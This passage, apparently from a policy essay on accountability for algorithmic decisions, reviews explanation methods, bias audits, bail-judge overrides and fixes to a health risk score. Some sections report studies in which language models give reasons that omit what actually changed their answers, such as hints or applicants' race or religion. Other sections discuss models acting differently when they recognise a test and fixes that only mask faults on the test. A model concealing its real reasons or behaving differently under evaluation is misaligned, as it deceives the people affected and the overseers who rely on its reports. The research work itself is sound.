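In *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) found the same ambiguity in real data. They used four methods to explain one prediction about one person, from a model with 12 inputs. SHAP gave a large weight to the first input, while a method based on counterfactuals gave the most weight to the ninth. On a German credit dataset with 20 inputs, a common type of opaque model allowed more than 100 different explanations of the "you would have qualified if" kind for each person. The EU's Court of Justice has suggested that such an explanation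 might satisfy the law, but it did not say how a company should choose among them.

Even when the explanation method is fixed, the choice of model can change the explanation. Bordt and colleagues trained two models on medical data. The models agreed on 94% of their predictions, but SHAP explained the same prediction differently for each. In another test, they trained one model on the original answers and another on randomly shuffled ones, and the explanations were hard to tell apart.

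This needn't worry a developer looking for faults in her own model, because she can try several methods and learn from each. But a lender writing to a rejected borrower who might sue has interests opposed to the borrower's, and can pick the reason that is hardest to contest. Bordt and colleagues conclude that post-hoc explanations can't serve the law's purposes in such disputes, and that testing the decisions directly is better. They are right about disputes, though a borrower who only wants to qualify next time can still use a true statement about her debt. A regulator could stop lenders from choosing the method that suits them by prescribing one method and its settings in advance, but that method would still be only one of several defensible choices.

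Rudin describes a worse failure, in which an explanation reproduces a model's outputs using information the model doesn't use. If criminal records differ by race, a simple formula that includes race may closely match a risk score that doesn't. The formula would then wrongly attribute a Black defendant's high score to his race. Rudin accuses ProPublica of making this mistake about COMPAS. The journalists' regression found a racial disparity among otherwise similar defendants, but that doesn't show whether COMPAS used race.

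### Do a language model's stated reasons match what changed its answer?

Language models can produce fluent explanations of their answers, and many generate written reasoning before answering, which researchers call a chain of thought. An investigator could rely on this reasoning only if it reflects how the model reached its answer. Researchers test this by changing a detail in the prompt that shouldn't affect the answer. If the answer changes, they check whether the written reasoning includes that detail.

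*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2023 test in which Miles Turpin and co-authors gave GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 a set of multiple-choice questions where the right answer always appeared at the same letter. On new questions, the models often chose that letter when it was wrong, and accuracy fell by as much as 36%. They wrote detailed justifications for the wrong answers and never mentioned the pattern.

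Anthropic, which develops Claude, tried the same idea in 2025 on newer models trained to reason at length. It slipped hints into quiz questions, such as a statement that a Stanford professor favoured a particular answer. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1's did so 39% of the time. The reasoning that left out the hint was longer on average, so brevity does not explain the omissions. These figures are rough, because they depend on who judges whether a passage acknowledges use of the hint. Anthropic also notes that the models could answer these easy questions without writing anything down, and that a harder task might force them to write out their real reasoning.

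*Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) reports research suggesting that a model's written reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to reach the answer. Otherwise, the model can keep writing out reasoning after the answer is settled. A model can decide whether to interview a job applicant without working through any steps, so the reasoning it writes for that decision may not show how it was made.

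The final answer a user sees may be less informative than the model's reasoning. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) reports a keyword search of output from 12 models, which found acknowledgment of a hint in 87.5% of reasoning passages but only 28.6% of final answers. *Lie to Me* (2026) gives the corresponding figures for GPT-oss-120b as 93% and zero. An applicant who receives only the final answer therefore lacks the part most likely to contain the reason. An investigator would want the full reasoning, but commercial developers often show even paying customers only a summary.

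The evidence from hiring is more discouraging. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) gave Claude 4 Sonnet résumés that differed only in signals of race or sex. The model's decision changed on 63 of them, and neither trait appeared in its reasoning.

In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) turned this kind of comparison into an automated search. A language model reads 30 sample applications and lists features that might affect a decision. Other software writes two versions of each application, one with the feature and one without, and the model under test decides both. The method flags a feature if it changes decisions more often in one direction than chance would explain and the model cites it in its stated reasons for no more than 30% of the changed decisions.

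In one example, Claude Sonnet 4 considered two loan applications with identical finances, one with an added sentence about the applicant's religion. It rejected one, saying the debt-to-income ratio was too high, and approved the other, saying good credit outweighed the same ratio. Neither response gave religion as a reason. Across 2,500 applications, the approval rate was 3.7 percentage points higher for members of minority religions.

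The search also found influences nobody had asked about. One model favoured job applicants who spoke Spanish, though the advertisement didn't mention languages, and two favoured loan applications written in a formal tone. This partly answers the complaint that an auditor without inside access finds only the faults she thinks to test for, although the search is still limited to features a language model proposes. When Arcuschin and colleagues secretly instructed a model to favour or penalise particular features, the method caught 85% of the hidden biases. But the effects it found in ordinary models were small, and the confidence intervals for about a third of them include zero.

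Grok 4.1 Fast mentioned applicants' likely race far more often than the other six models did, sometimes only to call it irrelevant to the loan. A reader would then know that the model had inferred the applicant's race, but not whether race had affected the decision.

### Are people any better at this?

Stated reasons can be incomplete and still be useful. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, asked whether a model's explanation of one decision helps an observer predict its next one. They had 18 models make predictions about people, such as whether an employee would soon leave, and explain each answer. Five other models then predicted what the first would say about a similar person, with and without the explanation. The measure is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

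(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If observers are right 80% of the time without the explanation and 86% with it, the explanation removes 30% of their errors. In the experiment, this gain ranged from 11% to 37%. But between 5% and 15% of explanations misled all five observers. For instance, GPT-5.2 had to choose whether a car should continue into four men or swerve into four women. It let the car continue and gave as its reason the principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it chose to swerve.

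A model's explanations of its own answers were more useful than explanations by other models, including stronger ones. Nisbett and Wilson's participants did only about as well as strangers at identifying what had influenced their judgements of a job applicant. The two experiments used very different tasks and measures, so they can't establish that models explain their own decisions better than people do. But they make it hard to argue that a recruiter's sincere account deserves more trust than a model's.

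The favourable result is compatible with the 63 résumés. An explanation that truthfully cites experience and education will help an observer predict most decisions, even if it omits the effect of the applicant's name, which changes one decision in twenty. But an applicant who suspects that her name counted against her needs to know about that effect.

Monitoring models by reading their reasoning may also be getting less reliable. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) quotes OpenAI's report that GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, shows "a substantial decrease" in how well others can monitor it this way. Davies and Bearman found that no leading developer publishes results from a full set of tests of whether its models' written reasoning is faithful. Outsiders can't run these tests without the raw reasoning text, so Davies and Bearman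 want developers to give it to qualified researchers and governments.

### Editing what the model represents

If a model's explanation leaves out a cause, an investigator with the model's weights can look for it in the calculation. Barez and colleagues describe how researchers found that Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59 partly by estimating the sum of something near 36 and something near 60. When asked how it got the answer, the model gave the method taught in schools, carrying the one, and left out the estimate.

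Karvonen and Marks used similar access to remove the bias their realistic hiring prompts brought out. Those prompts included text from a real company's careers page, or told the model to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Adding the company's text raised the gap in interview rates in favour of Black applicants from 2 points to 11 for Mistral Small, a model with public weights.

As a model reads an application, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers called activations. The researchers fed the models invented cases in which the person was either Black or white, and averaged the activations for each group. The difference between the two averages is a direction, a particular combination of the numbers that tends to change with race. Each applicant has a position along it. If the average position is 2 for one group and 6 for the other, the edit moves every applicant to the midpoint,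 4, and leaves the rest of the activations alone:

v′ = v − (v · u − b) u

Here v is the list of activations, u is the direction, v · u is the applicant's position along that direction, and b is the midpoint. The researchers did the same for sex. The edit reduced the gaps to under 1 point in most tests and under 2.5 points in all. Scores on a general knowledge test fell by 0.1 to 3.7 points.

The edit also helped identify a cause. When the researchers removed names and linked each applicant to a college instead, the models favoured those linked to historically Black colleges. An edit built only from explicit signals of race in unrelated cases removed most of that gap, which suggests that it came mainly from the models inferring race, not from the colleges' reputations. Researchers can't suppress a human recruiter's awareness of race to see whom she would otherwise have called.

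An investigator can edit a trait out of a model only if she already suspects that it affects decisions. Karvonen and Marks tested for bias between Black and white candidates and between men and women, but did not cover age or disability, which are central to Derek Mobley's case against Workday. Most of their résumé tests lacked detailed job descriptions. They could also edit only models with public weights, so an employer that rents a commercial model would need the developer to make the edit.

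Later work with the same résumés suggests that each model needs to be diagnosed separately. Arcuschin and colleagues found smaller gaps, of 3 to 5 points, in models that reasoned before deciding. *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* (2026) identified a direction for expertise and changed hiring rates by pushing models along it. Google's Gemma models were sensitive to a candidate's expertise when deciding whom to hire, but Meta's Llama models relied on other attributes. An employer that switched from one to the other would change what it hires for, even if it kept the same instructions.

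### Is it still the same system?

Kleinberg and colleagues' argument depends mainly on being able to rerun a model on altered cases, which is still possible with large models. But a single rerun has become harder to interpret. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same model can approve an application on one run and reject it on the next.

Suppose a model accepts a particular woman's application in 60% of runs, whatever name is on it. An investigator who runs the application once under each of two names will get different answers 48% of the time (2 × 0.6 × 0.4), and may wrongly conclude that the name mattered. Even with 100 runs under each name, chance could still easily produce a gap of 13 points. The investigator would need about 740 runs under each name for a gap of 5 points to pass the usual test of significance. Software makes that many runs practical. They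 would also show that the applicant was rejected by chance, despite a 60% probability of acceptance, which the employer might prefer not to tell her.

The employer's instructions also matter. Karvonen and Marks found gaps of 6 to 9 points in three commercial models that answered only yes or no after reading Meta's description of its culture. Asking the models to reason first removed the gaps, and telling them to be highly selective brought the gaps back. An audit's result therefore applies only to the instructions tested, which a manager can change in a minute without telling the auditor. Anyone can read the instructions, but they don't determine the decision the way the lines of a rule-based program do.

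A vendor can also replace the model behind its product without changing the product's name. Gao and colleagues audited 14 language models and concluded that the direction of bias varies with a model's age, developer and size. New York's yearly bias audit could therefore be out of date a week after the employer publishes it. An auditor who tests the current version to investigate last year's rejection may find a bias that didn't exist then, or miss one that did.

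A system may also behave differently when it recognises a test, a problem the UK AI Security Institute discusses in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026). An auditor should therefore compare her test results with the system's decisions about real applicants.

An employer that runs a model with public weights on its own computers can solve much of this by storing the weights, instructions and settings with each application, but one that rents a model over the internet can store only its instructions and the answers. Once the vendor withdraws that version, the employer can't rerun the decision, just as it couldn't ask a recruiter who has left to judge the application again.

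## Who answers for a wrong decision, and can it be put right?

Even when nobody can rerun an old decision, a court may still be able to make somebody answer for it. If an official made the decision, that official is the obvious person to hold responsible. A higher court can reverse a judge, an agency can discipline or dismiss a caseworker, voters can remove an elected official, and a victim can sometimes sue for damages. A court can reverse a program's decision too, but a program can't be disciplined, dismissed, voted out or sued. How much this favours human decision-makers depends on how often officials face these consequences.

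### What happens to officials who decide wrongly

A successful appeal corrects the decision but usually has no consequences for the judge. Judges are disciplined for misconduct, such as taking bribes, and the chief judge of a federal circuit can dismiss a complaint just for disputing the merits of a ruling. Even misconduct seldom ends a judge's career. In 2020 Reuters examined 12 years of cases against US judges and found that nine in ten sanctioned judges returned to the bench.

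Suing a judge over a wrong decision is almost hopeless. In 1971 an Indiana judge, Harold Stump, approved a mother's request to have her 15-year-old daughter sterilised. He held no hearing, and the girl believed she was having her appendix out. After she married, she learned the truth and sued. In *Stump v. Sparkman* (1978), the Supreme Court held that judges are immune from damages for their judicial acts, even malicious ones, unless they clearly had no jurisdiction at all.

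Most other officials have qualified immunity. They owe damages only if they violated a right so well established that a reasonable official would have known about it, and their employer normally pays. The law professor Joanna Schwartz studied civil rights cases against police in 44 large jurisdictions and reported in 2014 that officers had personally paid 0.02% of the money plaintiffs received. Benefits officials can have even more protection from lawsuits. In *Schweiker v. Chilicky* (1988), people who had wrongly lost their disability benefits had them restored on appeal, with back payments. The Supreme Court would not let them sue the officials for the harm they had suffered in the meantime, even if the officials had violated the Constitution.

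A recruiter faces little legal risk, because most federal appeals courts hold that Title VII lets a rejected applicant sue the employer but not the individual who rejected her.

Voters can remove many state judges, but they react to the mistakes they can see. McKay (2025), in *Who decides?*, points out that a bail judge's mistake is visible only if she was lenient. In 2018, California voters recalled Judge Aaron Persky, who had sentenced a student to six months in jail for sexual assault. The same year, a Kentucky judge set bail at $7,500 for a man facing drug and gun charges. He couldn't pay and spent 83 days in jail before his trial. Nobody can show that he would have come to court if the judge had released him, so voters can't tell whether detaining him was a mistake.

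Elections change how judges decide. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) found that just before a vote, judges up for re-election were much more likely to follow an algorithm's advice to detain high-risk defendants, and that they returned to their usual practice soon afterwards. Misconduct by released defendants hardly changed, so the threat of losing office did not make the judges' use of the algorithm more effective.

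### How blame for software gets lost

In 1996 the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum described four barriers to accountability in a society that delegates decisions to computers. She and her colleagues have since applied them to machine learning (Cooper, Laufer et al., 2022).

When many people contribute to a system, none of them seems responsible for the result, a barrier to accountability known as "many hands." In Michigan, a contractor recommended automating fraud findings, vendors built the program, the agency approved its rules and clerks clicked the buttons.

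The second barrier to accountability is the habit of treating bugs as unavoidable. Arkansas's miscoding of cerebral palsy was an ordinary bug that could have been avoided. The makers of learned models have a better excuse. COMPAS is wrong about a third of the time, so its maker can truthfully say of any particular wrong score that the program was working as designed.

Nissenbaum's third barrier is blaming the computer, as when the nurse told Tammy Dobbs that the computer had cut her hours of care. The officials who chose the formula had a better explanation, but they weren't there to give it, and the nurse may not have had one.

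The last barrier arises when companies claim ownership of software but deny liability for the harm it does. In 2017 Christian Rodgers was shot dead in New Jersey, and prosecutors charged a man whom a court had released on a gun charge days before. The court had used the Public Safety Assessment, a risk score developed by a private foundation. Rodgers's mother sued the foundation, claiming that the score was a defective product. In *Rodgers v. Christie* (2020), a federal appeals court ruled that the score was not a product under New Jersey law because it was information and guidance, not a tangible thing.

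These barriers are real, but similar ones protect people who make decisions without software. Large offices divided responsibility among many people long before they had computers, and a caseworker can blame the rules as easily as the machine. Judges also have stronger protection than software companies. Someone harmed by a wrong bail decision cannot sue the judge, but may be able to sue the developer of the risk score. The foundation won because of how one state defines a product, which its legislature could change, and the court in *Mobley v. Workday* has already let applicants pursue a vendor directly.

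### A person to sign off

The usual remedy is to require a person to approve or reject what the software recommends. Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, surveyed 41 such policies and found two flaws. First, people are mostly unable to do the job the policies give them. They accept bad recommendations and override good ones. Second, because the policies rely on people doing that job well, they make faulty tools look safe and let agencies and vendors avoid responsibility. If something goes wrong, the blame falls on the caseworker who signed off on the decision. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls someone in that position a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash.

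Green would put the burden on the institution instead. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one at all and produce evidence that its proposed oversight works. The public would then have to review and approve the plan. Michigan's agency could hardly have shown that its clerks could recognise an honest claimant from what was on their screens.

People sometimes catch a bad score. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, staff who decide whether to investigate reports of child neglect see a risk score for each family. A technical fault made some scores wrong. Maria De-Arteaga and co-authors reported in 2020 that staff were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, although they didn't know about the fault. Staff had also heard the caller's account and could look up the family's records. A reviewer who sees only the score, or has only a minute to decide, can't check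 it against that information.

### What Kentucky's judges did with the advice

Bail provides the best field evidence on oversight because courts record both the recommendation and the decision. In 2011 Kentucky's risk score gave points for 12 facts about a defendant, including seven for a new charge while another case was pending and two for not having had a verified local address for a year. Judges saw only the resulting level: low (0–5 points), moderate (6–13) or high (14–24). That June a new law recommended that judges set no money bail for low- and moderate-risk defendants. These defendants made up 90% of cases, but in the preceding months judges had set no money bail for only 32% of them.

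Judges could still disagree, and many did. Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac calculate in a brief for the American Constitution Society (2018) that if judges had complied fully, the release rate for these defendants would have risen by 37 percentage points. It rose by four, from 63% to 67%. Stevenson's own study of the law, also from 2018, found that judges changed their bail practices significantly at first but returned to their old habits over time.

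Albright used the same law to separate the effect of a recommendation from that of a prediction. Judges had been getting the risk levels before June 2011, but now defendants with 13 points came with a recommendation for leniency and those with 14 did not. As an invented example, suppose the share of defendants avoiding money bail rose from 24% to 34% among those with 13 points after the law, and stayed at 18% among those with 14. The gap would have grown from 6 percentage points to 16, and the recommendation would account for the extra 10. The 2025 version of the study lowers the actual estimate from a 50% increase to 30–40%, because judges had ignored the risk level in about a fifth of cases before the law told them to consider it.

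This is compatible with the small rise in releases. Many defendants had already been paying bail and going home, so when judges stopped requiring it, those defendants went free as before.

Lenient decisions rose by about 15 points among people charged with misdemeanours who had no risk factors, although judges could hardly have learned anything new from a "low risk" label. This fits Albright's view that the advice protects judges from blame, in this case by shifting some of the blame for a bad release to the legislature. But judges could also see from the law what the legislature wanted, and some may simply have deferred to it.

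Albright found that Black defendants gained less from the same advice than white defendants with identical scores, mainly because judges in areas with more Black defendants were less likely to follow it. The Intercept (2020) reports a 2019 finding that Kentucky judges were more likely to override a moderate score and set cash bail when the defendant was Black. In *Judging Risk*, Garrett and Monahan found that Virginia judges also differ greatly in how they use the state's sentencing risk tool, which others have praised as a national model.

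### Are overrides any good?

A judge who overrides the software might have information that the software doesn't use. Angelova and colleagues tested this with 37,855 cases that 62 bail judges heard between October 2016 and March 2020 in a large mid-Atlantic city. The judges overrode the software's recommendation in 18% of cases, including about 12% of recommendations to release and more than half of recommendations to detain.

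The researchers compared each judge with the algorithm at her own release rate, because it would be unfair to call her inaccurate for preferring to release more people than the algorithm's designers did. Suppose she releases 80 of 100 defendants and 14 of them miss court or get arrested again. If releasing the 80 with the lowest risk scores would have produced only 12 such cases, her overrides account for the two extra cases. She will have jailed some of the 80 low scorers, so the researchers estimated how they would have behaved if released, using similar defendants who happened to come before more lenient judges, as Arnold and colleagues did in New York.

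On average, overrides increased misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or 15%. Ninety per cent of judges did worse than the algorithm, and nearly 70% did no better than if they had picked cases to override at random. The 10% who beat it overrode about as often as their colleagues and for defendants who seemed similar, but they made better use of information the algorithm lacked. In a survey, the better judges said they gave more weight to mental health, drug use and whether the defendant could afford bail. The worse judges gave far more weight to demographic factors such as race and were more likely to have worked in law enforcement. They also jailed more low-risk people after hearing about a serious violent crime by a defendant another judge had released.

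Forbidding overrides would have improved most judges' decisions but made the best judges' worse. To keep only the good overrides, a court would have to know which judges made them, and the figures on released defendants alone can't show that. Without the random assignment of judges, the same data would have been consistent with anything from 0% to 98% of judges doing worse than the algorithm.

A log of overrides therefore makes a person easier to identify but not much easier to judge. It can also make her too reluctant to override a recommendation to detain. If she overrides one and the defendant commits a crime, the log shows that she ignored a warning. If she follows it and jails a harmless man, there is no override to log and no visible mistake. She answers for disagreeing with the software. Its designer is supposed to answer for the rest, but the Rodgers case suggests that in practice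 the designer may not have to.

A court could reduce this problem by having judges record their own assessment of some defendants before they see the score. It could then examine the cases where judge and score agree as well as those where they differ. Stevenson, in an article for *The Hill*, argues that judges should answer publicly for how they use risk scores, particularly if they are elected, and that courts must publish the scores' effects. Given how elections affect judges, those figures should include how many low-risk people each judge jails.

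### Changing what a score predicts

If sanctions seldom reach anyone, correction matters more. Mullainathan (2019) makes a bolder claim for software on this point in *Biased Algorithms Are Easier to Fix Than Biased People*, which compares two of his own studies. The first, with Marianne Bertrand, showed that employers preferred applicants with white-sounding names. The second, with Ziad Obermeyer and others, found racial bias in a risk score that US health systems used to choose patients for extra care. The researchers had a working fix for the score within months, but fifteen years after the first study nobody had a reliable way to correct the employers' bias.

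The score was meant to find people with complicated health needs, such as diabetes combined with heart disease. Patients above a high cut-off qualified automatically for a programme that gave them extra help from staff who knew their case. Black patients at that cut-off were considerably sicker than white patients with the same score. The article in *Science* estimates that the Black share of patients selected would have risen from 17.7% to 46.5% if the programme had chosen equally sick patients of both races.

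The cause was the outcome that the developer had told the model to predict, which was how much each patient's care would cost. The model predicted costs about equally well for both races. But the health system spends less on Black patients than on equally sick white patients, so a low predicted cost didn't mean good health. Obermeyer and co-authors trained three new models on the same records, changing only the outcome:

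| Outcome the model predicts | Black share of the patients it rates in the riskiest 3% |
|---|---|
| Total cost of care | 14.1% |
| Cost of emergency visits and hospital stays | 21.0% |
| Number of active chronic conditions | 26.7% |

In a talk, *Discrimination by Algorithm and People* (2019), Mullainathan describes contacting the manufacturer and expecting a denial. Instead the company repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and confirmed the result. In its data, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. A revised model that predicted health as well as cost reduced the excess to 7,758:

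(48,772 − 7,758) / 48,772 ≈ 84%

That is a large improvement from one change to the target, and the company could test it before changing anyone's care. But the 84% describes scores recalculated from stored records, so it doesn't measure how many more Black patients later received help or whether they became healthier.

In a reply that Albright quotes, the company also said that its score was "just one of many data elements" in choosing patients, implying that doctors had the final say. Obermeyer and co-authors had checked this and found that doctors' decisions corrected only a small part of the bias, far less than changing the outcome the score predicted did. The Kentucky results also suggest that a recommendation can influence people who are free to ignore it.

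### Can training do the same for people?

Mullainathan writes that implicit bias training, which tries to make people aware of prejudices they don't notice, has "a modest impact at best". The research mostly supports him. Edward Chang and co-authors randomly assigned about 3,000 employees of a global company to an hour of online diversity training or a course on another subject, and reported in 2019 that the training improved some attitudes but changed behaviour very little. A review of 492 studies by Patrick Forscher and co-authors the same year found that researchers could slightly shift people's scores on tests of implicit bias, but found no evidence that this changed what people did. When New York's police force trained its officers, evaluators detected no effect on racial disparities in enforcement.

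Employers have better options than an hour of training, though. The health score's developer changed the model's task, and an employer can also change what it asks of its staff and how it checks them. A 2006 study of 708 US workplaces by Alexandra Kalev, Frank Dobbin and Erin Kelly found that diversity training did little to bring more women and Black employees into management. Employers did better when they made particular people responsible for results.

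Publicity can reduce bias too. Joseph Price and Justin Wolfers found that NBA referees called more fouls on players of another race, and the finding made national news in 2007. With Devin Pope, they later studied the seasons after that and found that the bias had disappeared, apparently without any new training or incentives from the league. Cameras record every call a referee makes, and anyone can count them, which isn't true of recruiters' decisions. Mullainathan's comparison is fair to ordinary recruiters, whose decisions nobody counts, but it doesn't show that people can't change.

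Courts can also sometimes correct many human decisions at once. Two Pennsylvania judges took money from people connected with private detention centres, and one of them, Mark Ciavarella, sent large numbers of children there. In 2009 the state's Supreme Court threw out thousands of his juvenile convictions without deciding whether each child was guilty. It could do so because, as with Robodebt's mass repayments, a single cause tainted every case. A court can't correct bias spread across hundreds of recruiters this way, because the decisions have no single cause.

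### Repairs that nobody makes, or that don't last

The health score is a favourable example because its owner cooperated. When Upstart's monitor found a lending model with a smaller racial gap, the company objected to the loss of accuracy. Amazon instead abandoned a program it had built to screen CVs after finding that it discriminated against women. Mullainathan points out in his talk that the program had learned from Amazon's own recruitment, so withdrawing it, which many people saw as a victory, left the original process in place.

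One owner can also spread a fault much further than one official could. Mullainathan estimates that the health score affected roughly 100 million people. A single update could correct the score everywhere, but until someone checked it, every hospital that used it made the same mistake, and a patient who changed hospitals might face that mistake again. An update doesn't help people whom the old version passed over. The owner could find them by rerunning old records, if it had kept the records and was willing to look.

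Mullainathan makes his claim conditional on "proper regulation", which he says the United States doesn't have. Such regulation would include stored data and a well-funded agency with trained auditors. Colorado's 0.4 of an employee falls well short of such an agency.

Large language models pose a further difficulty because they don't have a single target like the cost of care. Developers usually correct a model by training it further on examples of good behaviour, and the correction may not extend beyond situations like those examples. In 2026 Anthropic reported that training a model on ethical dilemmas similar to those in one of its safety tests reduced misbehaviour on that test but not on separate audits. The company called such fixes risky because they make a fault harder to detect without removing much of it. Training on documents about the model's principles and on stories about AIs that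 behave admirably carried over better.

A repair to a hiring tool could also work only on the test, although those experiments weren't about hiring. A vendor might train away a preference for white names in short test prompts but leave it intact for full CVs and real job descriptions. The vendor's own audit would then show a successful repair. An employer can find out only by testing the corrected model on applications like those it receives, including some the vendor has never seen.
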